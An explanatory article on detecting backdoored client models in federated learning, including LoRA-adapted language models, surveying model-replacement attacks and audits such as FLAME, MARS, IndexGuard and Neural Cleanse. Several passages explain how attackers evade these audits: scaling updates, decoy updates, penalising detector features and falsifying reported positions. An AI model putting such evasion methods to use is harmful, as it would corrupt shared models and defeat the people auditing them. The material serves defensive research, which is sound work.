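# Auditing federated-learning clients for backdoors before aggregation, when some or all of them are poisoned

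## What does an auditor see when clients send in their models?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties, called clients, hold and do not want to share. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a single global model and sends it back for more training. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the standard example of a phone keyboard that gets better at predicting the next word from its users' text messages, while the messages stay on the phones. Such systems can have millions of clients. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *FedGT*, write about much smaller systems of up to 50 institutions, such as hospitals that train a diagnostic model together or banks that look for money laundering.

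The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check what they trained on. A client's model may carry a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's output when a particular feature appears in the input. The client's owner may have planted it on purpose or may not know about it. An auditor, usually the server, can examine each model before it is averaged with the others. Any share of the clients in a round may be backdoored, from none to all, and the auditor does not know the share in advance. Many published audits look for outliers, a method that assumes most clients are clean. The share of backdoored clients affects how many of them an auditor catches and how many clean ones it wrongly flags, and so does what the auditor has available for the audit.

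### One round, step by step

A round of training has four steps.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model.
2. Each of these clients trains the model further on its own data, usually for a few passes.
3. Each client sends back its update, which is the difference between the model it trained and the global model it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model. This is aggregation, and it produces the global model for the next round.

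Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the last step as

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

where $G^t$ is the global model in round $t$, $L_i^{t+1}$ is the model that client $i$ trained, $n$ is the number of clients in the whole system, $m$ is the number that take part in the round, and $\eta$ is a learning rate that the server sets. If $\eta = n/m$, the factor in front of the sum becomes $1/m$ and the new global model is the plain average of the submitted models.

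Many systems use a weighted average instead. The formula in *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) weights each client in proportion to the amount of data it trained on. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, gives every client the same weight, because a dishonest client could otherwise gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

The image classifier of Bagdasaryan and colleagues has 2.7 million weights, and 10 of its 100 clients take part in each round, so the server receives ten lists of 2.7 million numbers per round. The server knows the global model $G^t$, so it can add $G^t$ to a client's update to get the client's full model, or subtract $G^t$ from the full model to get the update. The ten lists differ even if every client is honest, because the clients' data come from different distributions (non-IID data).

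### How a backdoor survives the average

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify inputs containing a particular pattern, the trigger. It dates the first such attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as one class, the target. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class. A trigger can also be an ordinary feature of the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image model classify green cars as birds, and made a keyboard model finish certain sentences with a word of their choice.

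The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate, the fraction of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output. Researchers who planted the backdoor can measure this rate easily because they know the trigger, but an auditor may not know it.

A small example shows what averaging does to a backdoor. Near the end of a global model's training, one of its weights is 0.50, and the backdoor works once this weight reaches 0.80. (A real backdoor spreads over many weights.) Ten clients take part, and the server takes the plain average. The honest updates to this weight are small, about 0.02 up or down, and cancel out.

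| Backdoored clients, out of 10 | Update that each of them sends | Weight after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | 0.53 |
| 1 | +3.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | +0.30 | 0.65 |
| 10 | +0.30 | 0.80 |

A single client that sends its backdoored model as it is moves the weight a tenth of the way, and the backdoor is lost in the average. If the client multiplies its update by ten, the average lands exactly on the backdoored model. In general, a client that wants the global model to become $X$ submits

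$$\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G^t) + G^t$$

which works because the honest updates nearly cancel when training is close to its end. An update of 3.00 among updates of 0.02 is easy to notice. When all ten clients carry the same backdoor, none of them has to scale anything, and no update stands out from the rest.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this scaling in 2018 under the name of model replacement, and Li and colleagues count their attack as the first backdoor attack on federated learning. The attacker controls one or a few clients, such as phones infected with malware. The attacker chooses the training data, procedure and settings on those clients, can alter the weights before submitting them, and can change approach from round to round. The attacker does not control how the server aggregates or what the other clients do, and the paper assumes that all the other clients train honestly.

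In the image task, one compromised client multiplied its update by 100 and submitted it in a single round. The global model's attack success rate rose at once to almost 100% and then declined over the following rounds, while accuracy on ordinary images did not suffer. Poisoned data without the scaling had no effect in a single round. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, eight compromised clients were enough for an attack success rate of 50%. The paper also describes how an attacker can prepare for an auditor by adding a penalty to the training objective for whatever the server's detector would flag as unusual. This makes the update look more ordinary but weakens the backdoor somewhat.

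### Audits and other defences

Dao and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act. An audit takes place between submission and aggregation. Each client's model is checked, and the server leaves out the flagged ones. A defence inside the averaging rule limits the influence of extreme submissions, for instance by taking the median of each weight instead of the mean. A defence after aggregation modifies the finished global model, for instance by capping the size of its weights and adding noise to them. Client-side defences change how honest clients train.

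Only some averaging rules stop the 2018 attack. Dao and colleagues ran a scaled single-round attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and measured an attack success rate of 99.4% under plain averaging. The rate fell to 0.8% when the server discarded the extreme values of each weight before averaging (the trimmed mean) and to 0.0% when it capped the size of each update. Taking the median of each weight reduced the rate only to 49.8%. Krum, a rule that picks a submission close to others, left it at 75.8% because the scaled updates were close to one another, which made Krum more likely to choose one of them.

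Trimming and capping did much worse against compromised clients that sent unscaled updates whenever the server picked them. With 10% of the clients compromised, the attack success rate near the end of the attack was 58.2% under plain averaging, 48.9% with capped updates and 82.6% with the trimmed mean. According to Dao and colleagues, such statistical rules fail because these updates differ so little from honest ones. An auditor therefore has to look for differences in something other than the size of the updates.

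### What the auditor may hold

Papers on auditing often state that the server needs no clean data, but the meaning of this claim varies. Dao and colleagues assume a server that reads every update in the clear and has no clean validation data. They object to methods that give the server such data because, they argue, this contradicts the purpose of federated learning. In Li and colleagues' setting, the server has no data resembling the clients' data, but it can use any amount of unrelated (out-of-distribution) data and may alter the global model before sending it out.

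*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) presents FedMAST, an audit that needs no trusted dataset but relies on a history of updates. The server either fixes this history beforehand or builds it from earlier updates that it accepted as low-risk. In the second case, a backdoored update that the server accepts by mistake becomes part of the standard for judging later ones.

Other methods openly use clean data. In FLTrust, an older method described in *ProtegoFed* (2026), the server computes an update from its own clean dataset and weights each client by how well the client's update agrees with it. Xhemrishi and colleagues give their server 100 clean examples and regard this as a minor assumption. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), the server instead sends each submitted model to other clients, which run it on their own data in protected hardware and vote on whether it is poisoned. This method can't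 be used when clients do not check one another.

An auditor can also have models instead of data. NIST cites Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which trains a meta-classifier, a model that takes another model as input and predicts whether that model has a backdoor. Training it requires correctly labeled examples of both clean and backdoored models.

The table sets these holdings apart. A "clean reference" is anything that the auditor knows to be free of backdoors.

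| The auditor holds | Is it a clean reference? | What the auditor can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models submitted in the round | No | Compare them with one another, or examine each alone | Dao and colleagues |
| The global model it sent out | Only if earlier rounds and the server itself were clean | Separate a client's own update from what the client received; alter the model and watch the response | Li and colleagues |
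| A history of accepted updates | Only if the earlier verdicts were right | Compare a client with past rounds | *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* |
| Unrelated data | Clean, but unlike the clients' data | Run the submitted models on it; use it to plant a test behaviour | Li and colleagues |
| Clean data for the task | Yes | Measure accuracy; train a clean model | Xhemrishi and colleagues |
| A clean model or update | Yes | Measure how far each client departs from it | FLTrust |
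| Labelled clean and backdoored models | Yes, the clean part | Train a classifier that judges models | MNTD |

The global model in the second row may be poisoned, even though the auditor sent it out. A backdoor from an earlier round can persist in it. One of the word-prediction backdoors of 2018 stayed effective for more than 20 rounds after a single submission, although its designers considered it a poor one. The server can also plant a backdoor itself, as in the attack on a language model in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026). An honest client that starts from a poisoned global model may return a poisoned model with an ordinary update, so an auditor who looks only at updates would miss the backdoor.

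Different audits use different parts of what the auditor holds. In a comparison audit, the auditor judges a client by how it differs from the other clients in the round. In a single-model audit, the auditor judges each client's model on its own, so the verdict does not depend on how many other clients in the round are backdoored.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Three rates describe how well an audit does.

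- The detection rate is the fraction of backdoored clients that the audit flags. Many papers call it recall or the true positive rate.
- The false positive rate is the fraction of clean clients that the audit flags.
- Precision is the fraction of flagged clients that are in fact backdoored.

The detection rate is undefined when no client is backdoored, the false positive rate when all clients are backdoored, and precision when the audit flags no clients.

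Precision also moves with the share of backdoored clients even if the audit itself behaves the same throughout. If $s$ is that share, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate, then over many rounds

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sD}{sD + (1-s)F}$$

High precision, meaning that most flagged clients are in fact backdoored, doesn't show that an audit is good if most clients in the round are backdoored. For example, if an audit flags 90% of backdoored clients and 10% of clean ones, then in a round of 100 clients with 5 backdoored, it flags 14 on average, and only 32% of the flags are right. With 50 backdoored clients, its precision is 90%. If all 100 are backdoored, any audit that flags anyone has 100% precision, even one that picks clients at random. If none are, its precision is zero.

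Published figures need careful reading for the same reason. Dao and colleagues measure precision and recall only in rounds with malicious clients, and the false positive rate only in rounds without any, so their false positive rate doesn't measure how many clean clients a detector flags during an attack. Xhemrishi and colleagues divide both kinds of error by the total number of clients. If their audit flagged all 15 clients in a round where 5 were malicious, its false-alarm figure would be 10/15, or 67%, while the false positive rate as defined above would be 100%.

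### When the server cannot read the updates

An auditor needs to read each client's update, but some systems deliberately prevent this because an update can reveal its owner's data. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that in a common kind of keyboard model, certain weights change only if the user typed a certain word, so the server could tell which words the user typed. They propose secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates and no other information about any individual update.

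In the basic scheme, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C want to add their values, 5, 12 and 70, with all arithmetic modulo 100 (only the last two digits count). A and B agree on 30, A and C on 45, and B and C on 80.

- A sends 5 + 30 + 45 = 80.
- B sends 12 − 30 + 80 = 62.
- C sends 70 − 45 − 80 = −55, which is 45 modulo 100.

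The server adds the masked values 80, 62 and 45, gets 187, and keeps the last two digits, 87, which is the correct sum of 5, 12 and 70. Each masked value looks random to the server. If C's 70 was a scaled-up backdoor, the server receives it as 45, the smallest of the three masked values.

The working protocol also handles phones that drop out halfway, since their masks would otherwise remain in the sum. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a version that still works if up to a third of the devices drop out. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that about a thousand clients with a million weights each would send 1.73 times as much data as they would without the protection.

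Secure aggregation hides nearly everything an auditor needs. Comparison audits and single-model audits both need individual models, and the server has only the sum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed in 2018 that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can neither detect the anomalous update nor trace it to a client. The protocol also doesn't stop a dishonest server from planting its own backdoor. *When the Aggregator Cheats* notes that it hides the clients' updates, but the server can still modify the final model.

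The problem has partial solutions. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions PEAR, which computes similarities between updates without decrypting them, and FedGT, by Xhemrishi and colleagues.

FedGT is based on group testing, a technique for finding a few infected people in a large population by testing pooled samples. The server sorts the clients into overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each group, so it sees one combined model per group. It tests each combined model for signs of poisoning. A decoding step then uses the test results, some of which may be wrong, to estimate which clients are poisoned. The main experiments use 15 clients in 8 groups of 4, and the server cannot recover the sum of fewer than 4 clients' models by combining the group models. Groups of one would be ordinary federated learning, and a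 single group of 15 would be full secure aggregation.

In one experiment, Xhemrishi and colleagues tested FedGT against malicious clients that relabelled pictures of horses as deer. With 5 malicious clients out of 15 and no defence, the global model misclassified nearly 40% of horses as deer. The two versions of FedGT reduced this to 18.32% and 5.32%. The second version flags clients more readily, including more honest ones.

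The same test probably would not find a backdoor with a trigger. The server tests a group by measuring how well its combined model classifies the 100 clean examples. False labels for horses directly worsen that performance, but a triggered backdoor leaves it largely intact. FedGT can use any other test, but that test would still have to work on an average of four models, in which one client's unscaled backdoor has a quarter of its original strength.

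FedGT also needs some groups without a malicious client. If every group tests positive, it flags all the clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose their groups so that, with up to 5 malicious clients out of 15, the chance that every group contains one is at most 20%. Their test cannot return all positives, because it clusters the groups by similarity and always declares the best-performing cluster clean. If all 15 clients were poisoned in the same way and the groups looked alike, the groups would form a single cluster, the test would declare it clean, and the audit would flag nobody.

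## How do audits that compare clients with one another work?

A comparison audit assumes that some clients in the round are clean and that the backdoored ones differ from them. The clean clients then serve as the clean reference that the auditor lacks. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of nine such audits, attributes their appeal to the amount of computation they save. Many tests of a single model work by searching for its trigger, which takes too much computation to repeat for every client in every round.

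### From updates to groups

Most comparison audits follow the same recipe.

1. The auditor turns each client's update into a list of numbers, its features. The simplest choice is the whole update. Some audits use only the last layer, where false labels in the training data leave the strongest mark.
2. The auditor measures the distance between every two clients. With 25 clients there are 300 pairs.
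3. A clustering algorithm sorts the clients into groups whose members lie close together.
4. The auditor decides which group is clean and leaves the other clients out of the average.

The two usual distances between updates $u$ and $v$ are the Euclidean distance and the cosine distance:

$$d_{\text{Euc}}(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_j (u_j-v_j)^2}\qquad d_{\cos}(u,v)=1-\frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

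The Euclidean distance between two updates depends on their size and direction, while the cosine distance depends only on their direction. The cosine distance is 0 for updates that point the same way, 1 for updates at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Suppose a model has only two weights, and clients A, B and C send the updates (2, 1), (1, 2) and (20, 10).

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
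|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| B and C | 20.6 | 0.2 |

Client C has sent ten times client A's update, much as an attacker does in model replacement. C is far from both A and client B by Euclidean distance, but by cosine distance C and A are identical and B is the outlier.

Clustering alone doesn't complete the fourth step, deciding which group to keep. If ten clients fall into a group of seven and a group of three, you can't tell from the distances which group is backdoored. Some audits keep the largest group, which works only if that group is the clean one. Even a clean majority doesn't guarantee this, because the clean clients may split into several smaller groups. Other audits compute a score that should be higher for backdoored models than for clean ones, and keep the low-scoring group, however small it is. They don't need a clean majority, but they fail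 if backdoored models don't score higher.

### Keeping the largest group

FLAME (Nguyen et al., 2022) is the audit that later papers most often use for comparison. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients and represents each client by its row of distances to the others. It clusters these rows with HDBSCAN, which determines the number of groups itself and can leave outliers ungrouped. The server keeps the largest group and flags all other clients. It then averages the updates it kept and adds noise to the resulting global model.

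In *MARS*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran FLAME on CIFAR-10 with 4 backdoored clients among the 20 in each round. Against model replacement, FLAME flagged all 4 backdoored clients but also 5 of the 16 clean ones (31.25%). Against 3DFed, a 2023 attack designed to evade audits, it flagged 55.63% of the clean clients and only 2.5% of the backdoored ones, so nearly all the backdoored clients were kept. Both results amount to nine clients flagged per round and eleven kept, the smallest possible majority of 20.

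Wan and colleagues also measured the updates themselves under the 3DFed attack. The backdoored updates could be smaller than the clean ones, and a backdoored update could resemble a clean one more closely than two clean updates resembled each other. The cosine similarity between a backdoored and a clean update was about −0.08, while two of the clean updates had a similarity of −0.54. 3DFed does this by training the backdoored model to stay near the global model, adding noise that makes the attackers' updates differ from one another, and sending decoy updates that look more suspicious than the backdoored ones.

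#### Directions and signs

One response is to compare finer features. The AlignIns audit, which Xu, Zhang and Hu present in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, uses two measures of direction.

1. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and the weights of the current global model.
2. For every weight, the server takes a vote on whether the clients want to raise or lower it. The winning sign is the principal sign for that weight.
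3. The server looks at the 30% of weights that a client changed most and computes the fraction of them that the client moved in the principal direction.
4. On both measures, the server expresses each client's value $x_i$ as a distance from the median, in standard deviations $\sigma$:

$$\lambda_i=\frac{x_i-\text{median}(x)}{\sigma}$$

5. The server flags a client if $\lambda_i$ is above 1 or below −1 on either measure. It shrinks any remaining update that is longer than the median length and averages the rest.

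AlignIns has no clustering step, but it still needs backdoored clients to be a minority. It takes the median and the vote on signs from all the clients in the round, so a backdoored majority would determine both. The proof of robustness by Xu and colleagues makes the stronger assumption that fewer than a third of clients are backdoored. The default limit of one standard deviation is also strict. If the values followed a normal distribution, about 32% of clients would fall outside that limit on each measure, even in a round without any backdoor.

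In the main experiment, 4 of 20 clients were backdoored and all clients drew their CIFAR-10 images from the same distribution. Xu and colleagues tried three attacks. The first used a fixed patch as the trigger. In the second, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each compromised client trains on one piece of the trigger. The third, Neurotoxin, puts the backdoor into weights that honest clients change little. The average attack success rate was 61.68% under plain averaging and 2.21% with AlignIns. A filter that removed exactly the backdoored clients would have given 2.06%.

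These rates describe the finished global model, and flagging was only part of what protected it. When Xu and colleagues gave the clients differing data, the attack success rate with a patch trigger was 47.04% without the last step, which shrinks long updates, and 1.70% with it. So the two measures had let much of the backdoor through, and shrinking the updates stopped it.

#### Loss on made-up data

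SafeFL, the audit that Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, compares the behavior of clients' models rather than their weights. This requires test data, which the server doesn't have, so the server generates some from the history of the global model.

In each of the first 25 rounds (for CIFAR-10), the server clusters the submitted models with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a preset number of groups. It averages only the largest group and stores the resulting global model. After that it constructs 100 artificial examples. It starts from arbitrary inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, picks two stored models 15 rounds apart, $w^{\alpha}$ and $w^{\alpha+15}$, and trains the earlier one on the artificial examples for 15 steps. This produces a model $\hat w$. The server then adjusts the examples to reduce

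$$\left\|\hat w-w^{\alpha+15}\right\|^2$$

and repeats the procedure 5,000 times with different pairs. The finished examples need not look like any client's data. They only have to move a model roughly as the clients' real data moved it.

From then on, the server computes every submitted model's loss on these examples, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Dou and colleagues expect malicious models to have higher losses. One version, SafeFL-ML, flags every client whose loss is above the median. The other, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and flags every client outside the largest cluster.

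Both versions need a clean majority, even though the loss has a fixed direction. The median splits the clients in half whatever their losses are, and SafeFL-CL chooses a group by its size and ignores the direction of the loss. The test data also depend on group size, so if backdoored clients formed the largest group in the early rounds, the server would build its test examples from poisoned models.

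With 30 of 100 clients running DBA on CIFAR-10, SafeFL-CL classified every client correctly. The published figures for SafeFL-ML are harder to accept, because Dou and colleagues write that it marks half the clients as suspicious in every round. Without any attack, its accuracy should then be about 50%, but the reported figure is 94%. With 30 malicious clients, it would have to flag at least 20 of the 70 clean ones, or 29%, but the reported false positive rate is 11%.

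Their figures for FLAME in the same experiment also need correcting. They report an accuracy of 82%, a false positive rate of 7% and a miss rate of 23%, but with 70 clean and 30 malicious clients, those error rates would give an accuracy of 88%. Swapping the two rates gives 82%, so the columns are probably reversed. If so, FLAME flagged 23% of the clean clients, which better fits its record in the experiments of Wan and colleagues.

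### Choosing by a score

Wan and colleagues attribute the audits' failures against the 3DFed attack to the features the audits compare. The length, direction and similarity of client updates are only loosely connected to backdoors, so an attacker can imitate clean values of all three and keep the backdoor. Their own audit, MARS, gives each neuron a score called backdoor energy, which should rise with the neuron's part in a backdoor.

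Ideally, the energy of neuron $k$ would be the average change in its value when someone adds the trigger to an input:

$$BE_k=\mathbb{E}_x\left\|F_k(x)-F_k(\delta(x))\right\|$$

Here $F_k(x)$ is the neuron's value on input $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is the same input with the trigger. The server has neither the inputs nor the trigger, so Wan and colleagues derive an upper bound that is the product of three factors: how strongly the neuron can magnify a change in what it receives (its Lipschitz constant), how strongly the earlier layers can do so, and how much the trigger changes the input. The last two factors are the same for all neurons in a layer, so MARS drops them and uses the neuron's Lipschitz constant as its energy, which the server can calculate from the weights alone. This energy measures how sensitive a neuron could be to some change in the input. MARS assumes that a backdoor caused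 that sensitivity, and the experiments have to support this assumption.

In MARS, the server keeps the highest 5% of the energies in each layer, since a backdoor should involve only a few neurons, and joins them into one list per client. It then divides the lists into two clusters using the Wasserstein distance, which ignores the order of the entries. Ordinary distances work badly because different clients may carry the backdoor in different neurons, so the high values appear at different places in their lists. For two lists of equal length, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between entries in the same place after both lists are sorted.

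Wan and colleagues illustrate the difference with three models. Two are backdoored, with lists L1 = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and L2 = (5, 5, 3, 2, 2), and one is clean, with L3 = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Sorting L2 gives (2, 2, 3, 5, 5), which differs from L1 by 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 0.4.

| Distance | L1 and L2 (both backdoored) | L1 and L3 | L2 and L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 6.16 | 5.48 | 6.16 |
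| Cosine | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

Only the Wasserstein distance puts the two backdoored models together.

MARS then computes the centre of each cluster and keeps the cluster whose centre has the smaller norm, meaning lower energies overall, as the clean one. It ignores how many clients each cluster contains. If the two clusters are closer than a threshold of 0.03, the server accepts all clients, so that a round without attackers does not lose half of them.

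On CIFAR-10, with 4 of 20 clients running 3DFed, MARS flagged all 4 attackers and no clean clients. The global model's attack success rate was 9.86%, compared with 9.34% in a run without attackers. Wan and colleagues also report that MARS made no detection errors when attackers were in the majority. A rule based on cluster size could not achieve this if the attackers clustered together.

Attackers can also exploit this fixed direction. Wan and colleagues tested attackers who know about MARS and add a penalty on backdoor energy to their training objective. MARS still caught all of them when the penalty's weight was 0.01 or less. At a weight of 0.05, the backdoored models had less energy than the clean ones, so MARS flagged 97.5% of the clean clients and none of the backdoored ones. The attack success rate reached 100%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 10%, no better than guessing among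 ten classes.

The two groups were still easy to tell apart, so Wan and colleagues changed the last step to keep the larger cluster. This variant caught every attacker at every penalty they tried, but it requires most clients to be clean, a condition MARS was designed to avoid. Attackers who suppress their energy and outnumber the clean clients would evade either version.

An audit can also score clients by how similar their updates are. FoolsGold (2020) assumes that backdoored clients send similar updates because they pursue the same goal, while honest clients' updates vary. It gives less weight in the average to a suspect client, meaning one whose nearest neighbour is unusually close. FLAME assumes the opposite, that the tight group is the clean one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wan and colleagues, FoolsGold caught all the backdoored clients under model replacement and none under 3DFed,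 whose added noise makes the attackers' updates look less alike.

### Language models and the positions of the largest changes

Federated training of a large language model usually leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Each client trains and submits only a LoRA adapter, a pair of small low-rank matrices that changes a layer's output. *INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) proposes an audit in which the server sees only which of the adapter's entries changed most, not their values.

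1. Each client trains its adapter and ranks the entries by the size of their change, ignoring the sign. The audit covers the adapter matrices attached to the query and value projections, two parts of the model's attention mechanism.
2. The client sends the server the positions of the $K$ largest changes, a set $S_i$. The server chooses $K$ once, in a short warm-up.
3. The server computes the overlap between every two clients:

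$$\text{IOS}_{ij}=\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{K}$$

4. It clusters the clients by overlap and computes each cluster's cohesion, the average overlap among its members.
5. It flags a cluster whose cohesion exceeds the median cohesion of all clusters by a set margin, unless that cluster is the largest.
6. The remaining clients send their adapters through secure aggregation, so the server gets only the sum.

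With $K=4$, if one client's largest changes are at positions 3, 8, 15 and 40 and another's are at 3, 8, 22 and 40, their overlap is 3/4.

IndexGuard combines two rules to identify the clean group. The first is a cohesion score with a fixed direction, where high cohesion counts as suspicious, as in FoolsGold. The second is a size rule that exempts the largest cluster, and it takes precedence. If most clients carry the same backdoor and land in one cluster, IndexGuard can't flag them however cohesive they are. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides less information when malicious clients are the majority, and that the server would then need information from elsewhere, but they call this case rare.

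The argument for cohesion is that all clients work on the same task, so their lists overlap somewhat, but backdoored clients with a common trigger also share the positions that the trigger occupies. If each client's list is stable, backdoored clients overlap more than clean ones whenever the trigger occupies a larger fraction of the $K$ positions than two clean clients share on average. The gap can be small. In one test with Llama-3.2-3B, 9 of 30 clients carried a backdoor triggered by a biblical writing style. Pairs of backdoored clients had overlaps of 0.28 to 0.41, pairs of clean clients 0.24 to 0.33, and mixed pairs 0.20 to 0.29. These ranges overlap, but the pattern across all the pairs separates the groups.

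In a test on AG News, a collection of news items to sort by topic, 6 of 30 clients were backdoored. IndexGuard classified every client correctly when the trigger was a fixed sentence, and its accuracy was 98.2% when the trigger was a rare word. An audit that flagged no clients would have been 80% accurate.

These results depend on the backdoored clients sharing a trigger, because otherwise they have no common positions. Dogani and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that a shared trigger works better for the attacker. When 3 of 10 clients used the same trigger, the attack success rate was close to 99% by the ninth round, while three clients with three different triggers reached an average of only 33.4% by the tenth. This argument is good when attackers coordinate, but weaker when clients picked up unrelated backdoors by accident.

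The audit also relies on clients to report their positions truthfully. Dogani and colleagues let attackers mix positions from a clean model into their lists. When attackers took only a tenth of the differing positions from the backdoored model, the audit's accuracy fell to 71.2%, below the 80% it would get by flagging nobody at the default share of attackers. Without any defence, this attack had a success rate of 55.1% after ten rounds. When attackers took half the positions from the backdoored model, the success rate without a defence rose to 82.4%, but the audit caught every attacker.

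As a remedy, Dogani and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic check that a list contains the largest changes in a hidden update. Their prototype takes about four seconds per client for an update of 32 numbers, a tiny fraction of the number in a real adapter. The proof would not show that the client trained on clean data.

### Letting the clients vote

CrowdGuard's voting clients compare the activations inside each submitted model with those of the global model, because a backdoor is expected to change the inner layers even when the answer stays the same. They do not look for errors, since a backdoored model answers ordinary inputs correctly. In FLShield, a related design, the validating clients measure how much each submitted model's loss on each class differs from that of the previous global model.

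BaFFLe, an earlier system by Andreina and colleagues, applies the vote to the new global model after averaging. Selected clients check whether the model's errors on their own data differ unusually from those of earlier global models, and the server discards the round if enough clients vote to reject it. This blocks a poisoned round but does not identify the client responsible.

All three systems need extra communication and clients willing to test models for others. In CrowdGuard and FLShield, clients also handle one another's models, so CrowdGuard runs the test inside protected hardware. Voting also has a version of the majority problem, because backdoored clients may be among the voters.

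Audits that use real data can also reach the wrong verdict. Ye and colleagues tested CrowdGuard on CIFAR-10 against DBA with 30% of the clients compromised. When clients held different mixes of classes or very different amounts of data, the attack success rate stayed above 90%. A clean model trained mostly on one class tended to predict that class, which looked much like a backdoor to a validator with other data. FLShield worked in most of the settings but failed when the mixes of classes differed severely.

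### Are the clean clients a usable reference?

According to Ye and colleagues, comparison audits assume that there "definitely exist benign clients which can serve as reference." That requires some clients to be clean and to resemble one another enough to serve as a standard. Their default experiments compromise 30% of clients, leaving the rest clean, and examine how closely the clean clients resemble one another.

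Nine audits were tested against the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) with 100 clients, 25 per round. An audit succeeded if it brought the attack success rate below 20% and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most three percentage points. A detection rate above 95% was generally enough to succeed. Below that rate, many backdoored updates got into the global model and kept the attack success rate high.

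FLAME, FreqFed and FLDetector succeeded in most settings. FreqFed compares the frequencies in the updates, and FLDetector compares each update with a prediction from earlier rounds. All three failed when the clients' mixes of classes differed most, with attack success rates of 91.87% for FLAME, 93.45% for FreqFed and 96.3% for FLDetector. In that setting, the clean clients differed too much from one another for the poisoned ones to stand out.

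An audit's reference for a clean client was sometimes wrong even when most clients were clean. FL-Defender computes the median of each feature across the clients and treats the list of medians as a typical clean client. Ye and colleagues found cases in which the features clearly separated clean clients from backdoored ones, but FL-Defender still failed, apparently because the median of one feature came from a backdoored client.

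Even with clean data on the server, FLTrust caught only about half the backdoored clients in most settings where clients' data differed. Its reference reflected the server's dataset, so honest clients whose data looked different were far from that reference.

Ye and colleagues conclude that detection before aggregation cannot resist backdoor attacks. Their CIFAR-10 results don't support so strong a claim, since four of the nine audits (these three and FLShield) succeeded in most of the CIFAR-10 settings. The results do support the narrower claim that an auditor who doesn't know how the clients' data differ can't rely on the clean clients to look alike.

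The audits also need some clients to be clean, and they assume that some are. Wan and colleagues point out that two very similar clusters can mean that all the models are clean or that all are malicious. MARS treats them all as clean, because Wan and colleagues consider a federated system made up only of attackers meaningless. That is reasonable if every backdoored client belongs to an attacker. But Dogani and colleagues mention honest clients that train on poisoned text they received through data collection or labelling. If all the clients in a round trained on the same poisoned text, their energies could look alike, and MARS would then accept them all.

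## Can an auditor find a backdoor by searching one client's model for its trigger?

Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes a model give one particular output, whatever else the input contains. If an unusually small change is enough, it is probably a trigger. Because this method audits a single model, it can work even when every client in the round trained on the same poisoned data, a case in which MARS could accept them all. Ye and colleagues object to the computing time it takes.

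### Comparing the classes of one model

Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It tests image classifiers and needs a small set of clean images. For a class $y$, the auditor looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of that pixel the pattern replaces:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

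Here $x$ is a clean image, $x'$ is the changed image, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The auditor adjusts $m$ and $\Delta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term is low when the model $f$ assigns the changed images to class $y$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the size of the mask, measured as the sum of its values. The result is roughly the smallest patch that makes $f$ assign any image in the set $X$ to class $y$.

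In a clean model, it takes a large patch to turn pictures of cars, dogs and ships all into birds. If the model has a backdoor with birds as its target, the trigger already does this, so the search can end with a mask about as small as the trigger. The auditor runs the search once for each class and compares the mask sizes $s_1,\dots,s_K$:

$$I_y=\frac{|s_y-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}\qquad \text{MAD}=\text{median}_k\,|s_k-\text{median}(s)|$$

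MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. The factor 1.4826 converts it to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The auditor flags the model if any class has an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median.

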